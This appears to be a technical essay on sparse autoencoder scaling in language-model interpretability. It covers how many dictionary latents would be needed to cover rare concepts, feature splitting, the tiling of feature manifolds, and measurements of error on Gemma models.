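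Designers of artificial test data for SAEs make similar assumptions. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark whose true features are known, feature frequencies follow Zipf's law by default, and the documentation notes that SAEs have difficulty learning very rare features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a version with about 16,000 features and assumes that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent. Nobody has shown that this assumption holds for SAEs trained on real language models, but it is a convenient starting point for an example.

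Suppose that a model knows a billion concepts, that their frequencies follow Zipf's law, and that a dictionary with n live latents has one for each of the n most frequent. The share of all concept occurrences that the dictionary covers is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000,000)

Each sum is close to 0.577 plus the natural logarithm of its last denominator. With 12 million latents, the ratio is 16.88 / 21.30, or about 79 percent.

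| Live latents | Share of concepts | Share of occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 68% |
| 12 million | 1.2% | 79% |
| 100 million | 10% | 89% |
| 500 million | 50% | 97% |
| 1 billion | 100% | 100% |

Whether 12 million latents are nearly enough depends on whether the goal is to cover occurrences or concepts. Covering 90 percent of occurrences takes about 119 million latents, while covering 90 percent of concepts takes 900 million. The performance target is closer to covering occurrences, because the model's average loss depends on what commonly comes up in text, but the two aren't identical, since a rare name can matter more to the next prediction than a common word does. For someone who wants to list every concept and check for dangerous ones, only the share of concepts covered (the middle column) matters, and it stays close to zero until the dictionary is very large.

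Each of the 988 million missing concepts is rare, but together they make up 21 percent of occurrences, so most pages of text would contain several of them.

We can also infer little from good coverage of occurrences about how many concepts remain uncovered. If the model represented a trillion concepts instead of a billion, the same 12 million latents would still cover 60 percent of occurrences, but only 0.0012 percent of the concepts instead of 1.2 percent.

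Zipf's law explains why the cutoff falls in proportion to width, but not why the constant is close to 1. If text contained one concept occurrence per token, the 12-millionth concept in this example would occur only once in about 256 million tokens. A dictionary that allocated its latents as the example assumes would include concepts that rare, but the real one only reached concepts that occur about once in 12 million tokens. One possible explanation is that the average token involves about 21 concepts at once, which is conceivable because the dictionaries averaged up to 300 active latents per token. Another is that many latents don't represent the next most frequent concept.

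### Concepts that may be too rare to find

Templeton and colleagues didn't estimate how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short, and that finding the rest in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had. Two months later, Olah made a rough estimate in "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. He put the number of features resolved by Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary at 13 million, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude also has information about small coffee shops in the city and can answer questions about street intersections. Olah presumed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which suggested that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary had resolved,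 or more than a billion.

Chris Olah saw other signs of a long tail. Claude could identify him, but the dictionary was far from having a latent for him. Models might also have features for memorized passages, and these features could be numerous and extremely rare.

Olah compared SAEs to a telescope that so far shows only the brightest stars. He thought that without a major improvement in the method, it might be "effectively impossible" to resolve features rarer than some threshold. These could be the vast majority of features, although each would matter less because it seldom comes up. He called them dark matter, in the older sense of things we can't observe directly but whose influence we can see. By analogy, we might study them indirectly. He left open whether some variant of dictionary learning could be orders of magnitude more efficient.

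The supply of training data is one reason to expect such a limit. An SAE can learn a latent for a concept only from activations in which that concept occurs. If a concept occurs once in a billion tokens, the SAE has to train on a trillion tokens to see it a thousand times. Templeton and colleagues reasoned that if every latent needs a fixed number of examples, training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. If a concept appears only ten times in a language model's training data, an SAE trained on ordinary text from that data has at most ten distinct examples to learn from.

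The estimate of a hundred times more features is less well supported, because it rests on what Claude can recall about one city and on the assumption that each thing it recalls has its own feature. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that assumption. The researchers studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city, in models whose training text is public. For each relation, they fitted a single linear map from the model's representation of the first item to its representation of the second. They then used the map to edit the first representation and checked whether the model's answer changed as intended.

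In OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the edits worked almost perfectly for relations whose pairs appeared together in the training text about a thousand times or more on average. Stars and their constellations appeared together about 21 times per pair, in roughly two trillion tokens. The model still named the right constellation 84 percent of the time, but the edits worked only 44 percent of the time.

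If each star and constellation pair had its own feature, the frequency rule implies that an SAE would need about 95 billion live latents to find it, which would make Olah's two orders of magnitude a conservative estimate. But the edits worked poorly, which suggests that the model may not store these facts as separate features. This evidence is indirect, because a linear map for a whole relation isn't a direction for one concept. Still, it shows that a model can know a fact without having the linear structure we would hope to find, and a wider SAE wouldn't help if that structure isn't there.

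Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar figure well known. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that "there may actually be a billion or more concepts in even a small model". He presented this as a belief and gave no calculation. The 30 million appears to be the total width of the largest dictionary, in which only about 12 million latents were alive. Olah's argument also gives roughly a billion, but the two figures are not independent estimates, because they come from the same company and concern the same work.

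### Which text the frequency comes from

The team measured how often a concept occurs by searching for its name with a space on either side. This can overcount, because a word like "lead" usually doesn't refer to the metal. It can also undercount, because text often refers to a thing by description, and a latent can respond to those references too. The latent for the Golden Gate Bridge activated on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, which a search for the English name would miss.

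If names account for only a fifth of a concept's actual occurrences, the concepts at the cutoff were five times as frequent as they seemed. The rule would still work for anyone who counts names in the same way, but a concept that actually occurs once in a billion tokens would need five billion live latents. Many concepts that matter to safety can't be counted by name. Deception, for example, can run through a whole conversation in which nobody uses the word, and the study gives no way to estimate its frequency. None of the four categories included concepts of this kind.

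A concept can be common in the text that trained the language model but rare in the text that trained the SAE, or the reverse. If it is rare in the model's training text, the model may represent it weakly or not at all, which leaves the SAE little or nothing to learn. The model may also represent a concept clearly even though it is rare in the SAE's training text, which gives the SAE few examples to learn from. Templeton and colleagues trained Claude's SAEs on a mixture very similar to the model's own, so they couldn't separate the two effects.

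Later work shows that an SAE's training data affects which latents it learns, even when the model stays the same. In September 2024, Anthropic reported that the 34-million-latent dictionary had few latents specific to biological weapons. The most relevant ones concerned materials for things like bombs and recreational drugs. After the team added synthetic text on the topic to the SAE's training data, the latent that best predicted harmful biological prompts responded to discussions of modifying pathogens, and another important one concerned the spread of viral particles. This preliminary report described a few latents and didn't measure coverage.

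*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives similar evidence from images. In SAEs trained on a vision model's representations of bird photographs, the concept "purple underparts" did not get its own latent. Very few of the photographs showed birds with that colouring.

If the number of latents needed depends on how often a concept occurs in the SAE's training data, researchers can reduce that number by making the concept more common in the data. Suppose they raise a topic's share of the tokens from one in a million, as in ordinary text, to one in a hundred. Every concept within the topic becomes 10,000 times as frequent. A concept that occurred once in a billion tokens now occurs once in 100,000, so by the rule the SAE needs about 100,000 live latents to represent it instead of a billion.

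Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tried a version of this on Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google. They started with an existing SAE with 16,384 latents. Using a sample of about 9,000 tokens of physics text, they retrieved 13.9 million tokens of related text from a general web collection and trained the SAE further on it. The specialised SAE had latents connected with a markedly larger share of the rare words in physics papers than did an SAE they trained further on the whole collection. Their measure was loose, since it counted a word as captured if it was among the ten words that some latent most strongly promotes. But the result suggests that a small SAE can capture rare concepts in a field chosen in advance.

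This weakens the case that looking for any particular rare danger requires a billion latents. It helps much less with listing every feature, because researchers can't oversample a topic they haven't thought of.

### Latents that don't match concepts one to one

A concept without a latent of its own may still be represented by a combination of latents. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. A thousand general latents can form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, although most would not correspond to any concept. The missing London boroughs may therefore be represented by combinations that the team's test didn't recognise as a match. Such combinations may be good enough for someone reading an explanation of one output, but they are less useful to someone checking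 a list of latents for dangerous concepts, since each latent in a combination could look harmless.

One concept can also take up many latents. Bricken and colleagues used the term "feature splitting" for cases where a latent in a small dictionary is replaced in a larger one by several more specific latents with similar directions and related meanings. Claude's 1-million-latent dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the 4-million dictionary had two, and the 34-million dictionary had eleven. Larger dictionaries also gain latents that don't come from splitting. For example, the two larger dictionaries had a group of latents about earthquakes with no nearby counterpart in the smallest one.

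Eleven San Francisco latents could count as one concept or eleven, depending on how finely someone wants to describe the city. They may be what Olah argues is missing if they separate its neighbourhoods and landmarks. But some latents might only separate sentences about San Francisco by a detail of phrasing, which would increase the number of latents without adding any concept that a person would list.

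*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes a third possibility, that a larger dictionary combines concepts a smaller one kept apart. For example, if a model represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six latents can have one for each, and it needs two active latents to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so it needs only one. Training favours the larger dictionary because it uses fewer latents at a time, even though it represents no new colours or shapes.

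To see how often this happens, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the latent directions of a GPT-2 small dictionary with 49,152 latents. The second SAE had 2,304 latents, with about four active at a time, and explained 55 percent of the variance in those directions. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. This result makes it hard to treat the number of latents as a count of basic concepts. Many latents could still be more than mixtures, since 45 percent of the variance was unexplained, and a latent for Einstein is surely useful even if it has parts.

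Leask and colleagues also compared dictionaries of different widths by moving latents from a larger one into a smaller one. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse mostly duplicated what was already there. In practice, they sorted latents by how closely their directions matched those in the smaller dictionary, which predicted the effect on reconstruction fairly well. When the width doubled from 768 to 1,536, 657 latents in the larger dictionary had no close match in the smaller one, and the other 879 largely covered the same ground as the original 768. Most of the added capacity at these tiny widths went to new information. Leask and colleagues did not test dictionaries as large as Claude's. They concluded that no single width is likely to give a complete list of basic units.

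The frequency rule already includes some of this duplication, because Templeton and colleagues measured it on real dictionaries that split and combined concepts. Extending the rule to a billion latents assumes that duplication takes up about the same share of a much wider dictionary. Between the smallest and largest dictionaries, the number of latents for San Francisco and the total number of live latents both increased elevenfold. This is consistent with a constant share, but it is only one example. If splitting and combination take up a growing share as dictionaries widen, a billion live latents will not be enough to cover concepts that occur once in a billion tokens.

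## A mathematical model of where new latents go

The extra latents in a wider dictionary can represent new concepts or describe familiar ones in more detail, and training favours whichever lowers the loss more. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, studied this by adapting a model that Brill had used in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) to explain why neural networks improve smoothly with size. In the adapted model, the number of features covered grows in proportion to width under some conditions, while under others most latents go to a few common features. The error falls equally smoothly in both cases.

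### The allocation problem

The model treats an activation as a sum of features. Feature i is present in a fraction p_i of activations and may occupy one dimension or several. For example, some language models represent the days of the week as points on a ring. Researchers call such a curve or surface a feature manifold.

If the dictionary gives n_i latents to feature i, the average loss on that feature is L_i(n_i). This includes the reconstruction error and the penalty on active latents, which has weight λ. Training then amounts to choosing the n_i that minimize

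p_1·L_1(n_1) + p_2·L_2(n_2) + p_3·L_3(n_3) + …

while the n_i add up to N, the width of the dictionary.

The loss splits into separate terms like this only if each latent activates for a single feature, its direction lies within that feature's subspace, and the subspaces are all at right angles. The model also assumes that training finds the best allocation. Real dictionaries break some of these assumptions, because feature absorption ties a latent to more than one feature, and features in superposition can't all be at right angles. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged both problems and accepted the assumptions "for the sake of expedience".

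The model also leaves out the amount of training data. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (Sous and Winer, 2026) studies a regression model in which features that never occur in the training data often dominate the loss. A wider dictionary couldn't learn such features either.

### When each feature needs one latent

In the simplest case, every feature is either fully present or absent. A feature without a latent has a loss of 1. One latent lowers that to λ, and a second doesn't lower it further. The best place for each new latent is therefore the most frequent feature that doesn't have one yet, so N latents cover the N most frequent features.

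Suppose that the frequencies follow a power law, with p_i proportional to i^(−(1+α)). The removable error is then proportional to the total frequency of the features that still lack a latent:

(N+1)^(−(1+α)) + (N+2)^(−(1+α)) + … ≈ N^(−α) / α

So the error falls as N^(−α), down to a floor set by the penalty. Researchers observe this kind of curve. In this model it is easy to interpret, because each live latent covers a different feature, so a dictionary with a billion live latents covers a billion features.

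### When common features keep absorbing latents

Several latents can represent a manifold better than one, because each can point to a smaller stretch of the curve or patch of the surface. Michaud and colleagues call this tiling. They assumed in their derivation that every feature benefits from tiling in the same way, with L(n) proportional to n^(−β).

At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another can't lower the loss. The last latent on each feature must therefore bring the same gain, so p_i·β·n_i^(−(1+β)) has the same value for every i. Solving for n_i gives

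n_i = κ·i^(−γ), with γ = (1+α) / (1+β)

where κ is whatever makes the n_i add up to N. What happens next depends on whether γ is above or below 1.

If β is larger than α, γ is below 1. The returns from tiling diminish fast enough that latents keep spreading to rarer features. The number of features covered grows in proportion to N, and the error falls as N^(−α), as in the simple case.

If β is smaller than α, γ is above 1, and the sum 1 + 2^(−γ) + 3^(−γ) + … approaches a finite total, Z. The most common feature then receives a share 1/Z of all latents, however wide the dictionary becomes. Coverage ends at the feature i where κ·i^(−γ) drops to 1, so the number of features covered is about (N/Z)^(1/γ), which grows as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). The error falls as N^(−β) because most of it comes from imperfect tiling of common features.

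For an example, take β = 0.163, the width exponent in GPT-4's joint law at k = 32, along with α = 0.5 and a billion latents:

1. γ is 1.5 / 1.163, or about 1.29.
2. Z is about 4.0, so the most common feature receives about 250 million latents. The second most common receives about 100 million.
3. The number of features covered is 250 million to the power 1/1.29, or about 3.2 million.

That is about one feature for every 300 latents. A dictionary with ten times as many latents would cover only about six times as many features. The constants are rough because the power laws may not hold exactly for the first few latents or the most common features.

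Latents can also be used inefficiently when β exceeds α. When every feature is a manifold, the ratio of features covered to latents approaches (β − α) / (1 + β). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.6, this is about 6 features per 100 latents.

A single manifold can cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues ran a simulation in which only the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed one latent, again with α = 0.5. When β was far below α, a dictionary with 100 million latents covered only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents tiled the manifold.

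We can check this result by hand, using β = 0.05 and measuring frequencies relative to that of the most common feature. With 97 million latents already on the manifold, adding one more lowers the loss by 0.05 × (97 million)^(−1.05), or about 2 × 10^(−10). A latent for the feature ranked i lowers the loss by i^(−1.5), which is a larger reduction only when i is below about 2.9 million. By the same calculation, covering a billion features would take about 420 billion latents.

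### Experiments with artificial shapes

Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle to test whether SAEs tile in practice. The loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, and levelled off only after several dozen. Each latent activated on a shorter arc as the number of latents grew.

Four latents at right angles can rebuild any point on the circle, so adding more helps mainly by reducing the penalty on the total size of the scores. A point halfway between two of the four latents needs a score of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total, while a latent pointing straight at it would need a score of only 1. With eight evenly spaced latents, the largest total for any point is 1.08, and with 24 it is 1.01.

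Higher-dimensional spheres could accommodate many more latents, and some took at least 10,000 without the loss levelling off. Between 100 and 10,000 latents, the slope of the loss curve for spheres of dimension 6 to 8 gave a β of about 0.05.

That estimate may be too low. It appears to describe the total loss, which has a floor because even a latent that points exactly at the data incurs the penalty. Ignoring a floor makes the exponent look smaller, as with the GPT-4 curves. A rough argument suggests a higher value. On a surface with D dimensions, the spacing between n latents shrinks as n^(−1/D), and the excess penalty shrinks as the square of the spacing, so β is about 2/D. That would be 2 for a circle and roughly 0.3 for the larger spheres. Brill has a similar rule for neural networks, with an exponent that is also inversely proportional to the dimension. With α = 0.5, only manifolds with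 more than about four dimensions would then cause latents to pile up.

The most reassuring experiment used points whose distances from the centre varied from 0.5 to 2. The loss levelled off at about 2d latents for a shape in d dimensions, which is enough for one latent in each direction along each axis. The result was the same with a different activation rule, JumpReLU, in which a latent activates only above a learned threshold.

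Thresholds probably explain why tiling stopped. On a circle of radius 1, a latent picks out a short arc if it activates only on points that extend at least 0.9 along the latent's direction. If the radius varies from 0.5 to 2, the same latent misses every point with a radius below 0.9 and activates on points at radius 2 up to 63 degrees from its direction, so it can no longer single out one part of the shape.

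Varying distance is also more realistic. In a July 2024 note for Anthropic, Olah argued that if a model represents intensity by scaling, each point on a manifold extends into a ray, with weak instances near zero and strong ones further out. Michaud and colleagues cite earlier work by Engels and others that found such variation in practice. They consider this probably the strongest argument that manifolds don't cause the harmful case.

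But the experiments didn't cover TopK, the rule behind the GPT-4 error curves. TopK compares scores with one another instead of with a fixed threshold. Ignoring any learned offsets, doubling the strength of a feature that occurs alone doubles all its latents' scores, so their order doesn't change. A TopK dictionary might therefore keep tiling even when the distance varies.

### Why the question remains open for real models

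Which case holds depends on α and β, and Michaud and colleagues could only guess at their values for a real language model.

To estimate α, they sorted the latents of two public dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 by how often each one activates. Between the 100th and 10,000th latent, the frequency fell with an exponent of 0.74 in one dictionary and 0.57 in the other. They took this to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But they define the exponent of the frequencies as 1 + α, so measured exponents below 1 would make α negative and rule out the harmful case.

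Neither interpretation is reliable, because both assume one latent per feature. If a thousand latents tile the manifold of a common feature, each activates on only a small part of it, so the sorted latent frequencies no longer show how common the feature is. The team also suggested a more speculative way to estimate α from the scaling laws of language models, whose published exponents of 0.07 and 0.34 would equal α if models learn features in order of frequency.

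The best evidence on tiling comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. It found that the model represents the number of characters so far in a line as a twisting curve that lies mostly in six dimensions. The study used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reads several layers at once, with 10 million latents. Only ten of them tiled the curve, usually with two active at a time. Interpolating between neighbours closely reproduced the average activations for 150 different character counts.

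Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes. All three tiled the curve in much the same way, whereas a small β should have made the wider ones divide it ever more finely. A few latents did split according to line width. The team concluded that the harmful behaviour doesn't occur in this setting. But this is a single curve with one underlying dimension, and by the rough 2/D argument, curves are the shapes least likely to produce that behaviour.

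Dictionaries for another model use latents less efficiently. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1 8B. For each of several concepts, such as years, colours and temperature, they added latents one at a time, choosing whichever most improved the reconstruction. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions that the concept's manifold occupies. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an account of this work by Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the team is based, describes one latent that responds to cold weather and another that responds to extreme heat, at opposite ends of the same temperature manifold.

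These results show that real SAEs allocate extra latents to manifolds. They don't give the value of β, which depends on how the gain changes as more latents go to the same manifold.

Knowing the dimensions of real manifolds would help narrow the range. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) found that concepts in vision models typically have two to four dimensions. If language models are similar, the 2/D argument implies that β might be about 0.5 to 1, which would be at least as large as α if α is 0.5. Zaher and colleagues report that the dimension and curvature of whole layers in Gemma 2 predict how quickly SAE error falls with width, but this result doesn't isolate individual features.

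Heavy tiling should also leave many latents with nearly parallel neighbours. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in the Gemma dictionaries. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents whose direction almost matched another's. In the one they examined, the matching neighbour was always dead. In an image classifier, a larger share of latents had close neighbours, but these could be duplicates.

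A more direct test would track a set of known manifolds across dictionaries of increasing width, as Gurnee and colleagues did for one manifold. In the harmful case, the number of latents on each common manifold should grow in proportion to the total. If the number levels off instead, β is effectively very large for that manifold. The improvement in loss from each added latent would give β directly. Measuring α requires the frequencies of the features themselves, so we would first have to group the latents that tile the same manifold or find the features another way.

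Tiling also isn't always wasteful. Vision models often use about ten neurons to represent the orientation of a curve, each responding to a range of angles. A toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) similarly split a continuous ring of features into discrete units. Ten latents for ten such units might describe the model well, but ten thousand probably wouldn't.

### Two feature counts from one error curve

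In the model, the error falls with an exponent equal to the smaller of α and β. A measured exponent of 0.163 could therefore mean that each feature needs one latent and α is 0.163, or that common manifolds take up most latents and β is 0.163. The table compares these two possibilities, with α = 0.5 in the second. The model matches GPT-4 only loosely, because GPT-4's dictionaries used a fixed k instead of a penalty.

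| Latents | Removable error, relative to 1 million latents | Features covered if each needs one latent | Features covered if manifolds absorb latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 1 million | 16,000 |
| 1 billion | about a third | 1 billion | 3.2 million |
| 1 trillion | about a tenth | 1 trillion | 680 million |

Covering a billion features would take a billion latents in the first case and about 1.6 trillion in the second. More precise measurements of the error wouldn't help distinguish the cases, because the two curves are nearly identical.

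The frequency rule from the Claude dictionaries can't distinguish the two cases either, because with these exponents the frequency at which a feature first gets a latent falls as N^(−1.163) in both. The cases differ in how many features are more common than that cutoff, and neither the error curves nor the tests on cities and elements measured that number.

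## Measurements on open models of what extra width adds

The GPT-4 error curves cover a single layer and don't show what the added latents represent. Open models allow closer measurement. Google has released hundreds of SAEs for Gemma 2 in the Gemma Scope collection, and several groups have trained the same SAE repeatedly on small models to see whether the results agree.

### How the exponent varies between layers

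Zaher and colleagues used 312 Gemma Scope dictionaries for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 532 for the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. They measured each dictionary's error on web text and fitted a separate scaling law at each layer. Most layers have dictionaries of only two widths, 16,000 and 65,000 latents in the 2B model and 16,000 and 128,000 in the 9B model.

At k = 50, Gemma's width exponent is high in the first layers, falls to a low in the middle of the model, and peaks again about five-sixths of the way through. OpenAI trained its GPT-4 dictionaries at the same relative depth. Gemma's exponents at that depth are within about 0.03 of 0.181, the value from GPT-4's joint law at k = 50.

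This agreement may be a coincidence. GPT-4's law has a floor and these Gemma fits don't, so the Gemma exponents are too low if a real floor exists. Three layers of Gemma 2 2B have enough widths to fit both kinds of curve. Their exponents range from 0.12 to 0.23 without a floor and from 0.38 to 0.40 with one, which is more than twice GPT-4's. Halving the error above the floor would take about 6 times the width at these layers, against 46 times for GPT-4. The direction of this difference fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models have smaller exponents.

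### Intrinsic dimension and curvature

Zaher and colleagues tried to explain the variation between layers by studying the shape that each layer's activations form. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, but the activations that occur in practice lie close to a shape with far fewer dimensions.

The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying on the shape. A sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, even when it is crumpled in three-dimensional space. The estimate compares each activation's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to its second-nearest, since these two distances tend to be more alike in higher dimensions. At the six layers with the most autoencoder widths, it gives an intrinsic dimension of about 15 to 26.

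Curvature measures how quickly the shape bends away from a flat patch, so a small ball has a more curved surface than a large one. To estimate it, the team fitted a flat patch to each activation's 30 nearest neighbours and another to its 200 nearest, then measured how much more of the variation the larger patch missed.

Higher dimension and curvature should both make reconstruction harder. A fixed set of k latents can only produce points on a flat piece of at most k dimensions, shifted by the learned offset. A shape with more dimensions needs more of these pieces to cover it, and a curved shape bends away from each piece.

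Layers with more curvature had lower exponents. In Gemma 2 9B, curvature alone accounted for 93 percent of the layer-to-layer variation in the exponent, and intrinsic dimension alone for 81 percent. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 98 and 88 percent.

Many properties of a network change smoothly with depth, so a strong correlation across layers can arise by accident. Zaher and colleagues therefore held out blocks of consecutive layers, along with the layer on either side, and predicted their exponents from the remaining layers. For the 9B model, a cubic curve in depth explained 18 percent of the variation in the held-out exponents, curvature explained 78 percent, and curvature and dimension together explained 96 percent. A relationship fitted to either model also predicted the other's exponents, with an R² of at least 0.92. These results make it unlikely that the correlation is an accident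 of depth, although both models belong to the same family.

### What 150 synthetic shapes add

In Gemma, the more curved layers also tend to have a higher intrinsic dimension, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. The team therefore made 150 artificial shapes in a 128-dimensional space. Each started as a flat sheet with 4 to 16 dimensions, and they bent all but 13 of the sheets with random waves of a chosen strength. On each shape, they trained SAEs with 32 active latents and widths from 256 to 4,096, using the same stopping rule throughout.

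| Share of variation explained | By intrinsic dimension alone | By curvature alone | By both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which error fell with width | 82% | 9% | 90% |
| Error left at 4,096 latents | 23% | 51% | 76% |

Dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the end. The SAEs reconstructed the flat sheets almost perfectly, with a normalized error below 0.00002.

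At the three layers of Gemma 2 2B fitted both with and without a floor, the exponent hardly depends on curvature when the fit includes a floor, so curvature probably predicts Gemma's exponents mostly because of the floor.

Curvature would leave error behind because following a curved surface can take more directions than there are active latents. Near a point on a curved d-dimensional surface, a dictionary needs d directions along the surface and up to d(d+1)/2 more for the ways it can bend. For d = 15, that is up to 15 + 120 = 135 directions, far more than the 50 active latents in the Gemma fits. The figures in the table leave out curved shapes with 6 dimensions or fewer, for which 32 active latents are enough.

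This residual should shrink as latents are added, because the surface between neighboring latents is closer to flat when they are closer together. Zaher and colleagues argue that it would remain even with unlimited latents, which seems too strong, since a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible activation would have no error. But halving the spacing between latents on a 20-dimensional surface takes 2^20, or about a million, times as many of them, so the "geometric wall" of the paper's title would be a practical limit. In their conclusion, the researchers are more cautious and leave open whether the wall persists at unlimited width. Neither the Gemma dictionaries nor the synthetic experiment, whose largest width is 4,096, can settle that question.

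### Forecasting from a single layer

Suppose a fit without a floor gives an exponent of 0.23 at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, and someone uses it to forecast the width needed at a layer whose exponent is 0.12. Halving the error takes about 20 times the width at the first layer and 320 times at the second, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 16. It is too low by a factor of 250 if the goal is to cut the error to a quarter.

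Some fits include a floor, which is error that remains however wide the dictionary is. The gap between the two kinds of exponent implies that the floor makes up about a third of the error of a 16,000-latent dictionary at the least curved of the three layers, and nearly two-thirds at the most curved. Halving the total error would take about 38 times the width at the least curved layer. At the most curved layer, no width would halve it at k = 50.

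OpenAI may have measured GPT-4's curves at an unusually favourable layer. If GPT-4 resembles Gemma, the exponent is lower in its middle layers than at the layer OpenAI chose, so estimates of billions or trillions of latents based on that layer are too low for the middle ones. Two small models from one family are weak evidence for this, but nothing published about GPT-4 suggests that its layers are all alike.

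The wider Gemma dictionaries may also have been undertrained, which adds more uncertainty. Google used 4 billion tokens for widths up to 16,000, 8 billion for widths from 32,000 to 524,000, and 16 billion for 1 million latents. If 4 billion tokens were enough for 16,000 latents, and the number needed grows as n^0.65, as it did for GPT-4, then the million-latent dictionaries needed about 60 billion. Those with 128,000 latents needed about 15 billion and received roughly half. As with the Llama dictionaries, undertraining can look like a floor, and it lowers exponents fitted without one. It probably can't explain why the exponents follow curvature so closely, since Google used the same schedule at every layer. But the values of the exponents and floors may not hold for better-trained dictionaries, whose curves might be steeper.

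### Linear and nonlinear error

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) studied what an SAE's error consists of. The error is the vector left after subtracting the SAE's reconstruction from the original activation. They call this unexplained part "dark matter", a term Olah had used more narrowly for rare features.

The method fits a single matrix that predicts the error vector from the original activation. The part it predicts is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error. If an SAE has failed to learn some features, and those features lie in directions that its latents don't use, a matrix can predict the error they cause. For example, if activations have three numbers and the SAE reconstructs the first two exactly but always outputs zero for the third, the error is (0, 0, x₃), which is a linear function of the activation.

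When an SAE selects which directions to use, it introduces errors that no matrix can predict. In the pentagon example with k = 1, the SAE reconstructs an activation along whichever of the two directions is closer. When the activation crosses the boundary between them, its error suddenly points the other way.

Engels and colleagues fitted matrices to predict the error vectors of dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted each matrix on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. The matrices predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the dictionary. The share was lower for wider dictionaries, as one would expect if they have fewer features left to learn.

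At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, the total normalized error followed 0.186 + 2.708·W^(−0.317), where W is the autoencoder's width. The team attributed the part that shrinks with width to features missing from the autoencoder. Nonlinear error stayed at about 0.122 from 16,000 to 1 million latents. Subtracting it from the constant 0.186 leaves about 0.064 of linear error that doesn't shrink with width. The last row of the table extrapolates the team's fit.

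| Width | Total error | Absent features | Other linear error | Nonlinear error | Nonlinear share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.311 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 39% |
| 1 million | 0.219 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 56% |
| 1 billion | 0.190 | 0.004 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 64% |

By this fit, a dictionary would come within 0.01 of its floor at about 47 million latents. The Llama law implies 1.3 million and GPT-4's implies 24 trillion, although those two laws describe dictionaries with 32 active latents. The result also isn't independent of the work on curvature, because both come from the same undertrained dictionaries.

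Engels and colleagues checked several widths at six layers and found that nonlinear error stayed flat as dictionaries widened at only two of them, layer 20 of the 9B model and layer 12 of the 2B model. At the other four, it fell somewhat, though those layers had too few dictionaries for a firm conclusion. At layer 20, the pattern held even for individual tokens. The small and large dictionaries mostly reconstructed the same tokens badly, and the large one had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error.

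The team then looked for unlearned features by training a new SAE on each of the two kinds of error from a 16,000-latent dictionary. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. The SAE still explained 41 percent of the variance in the nonlinear error, so it may well have found some structure there.

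Nonlinear error also affects the language model's predictions. When the team added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

Another experiment kept each dictionary's directions but replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best latents to combine. The nonlinear error hardly changed, at about 0.117, which suggests that a weak encoder isn't its main cause. But the fitted floor of the total error dropped from 0.186 to 0.136, so more than a quarter of the apparent floor came from how the SAE chose and scored its latents, or from uncertainty in the fit, rather than from Gemma's activations.

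### Whether dictionaries converge on one set of latents

If a model has a definite list of features and SAEs recover it, then two SAEs trained separately on the same activations should mostly find the same latents, and both should approach the full list as they get wider. Leask and colleagues called such a list canonical if its units are unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Their Einstein example, in which a second SAE decomposed one latent into several meanings, is evidence against the claim that latents can't be broken down further. Comparing separately trained SAEs tests whether the units are unique.

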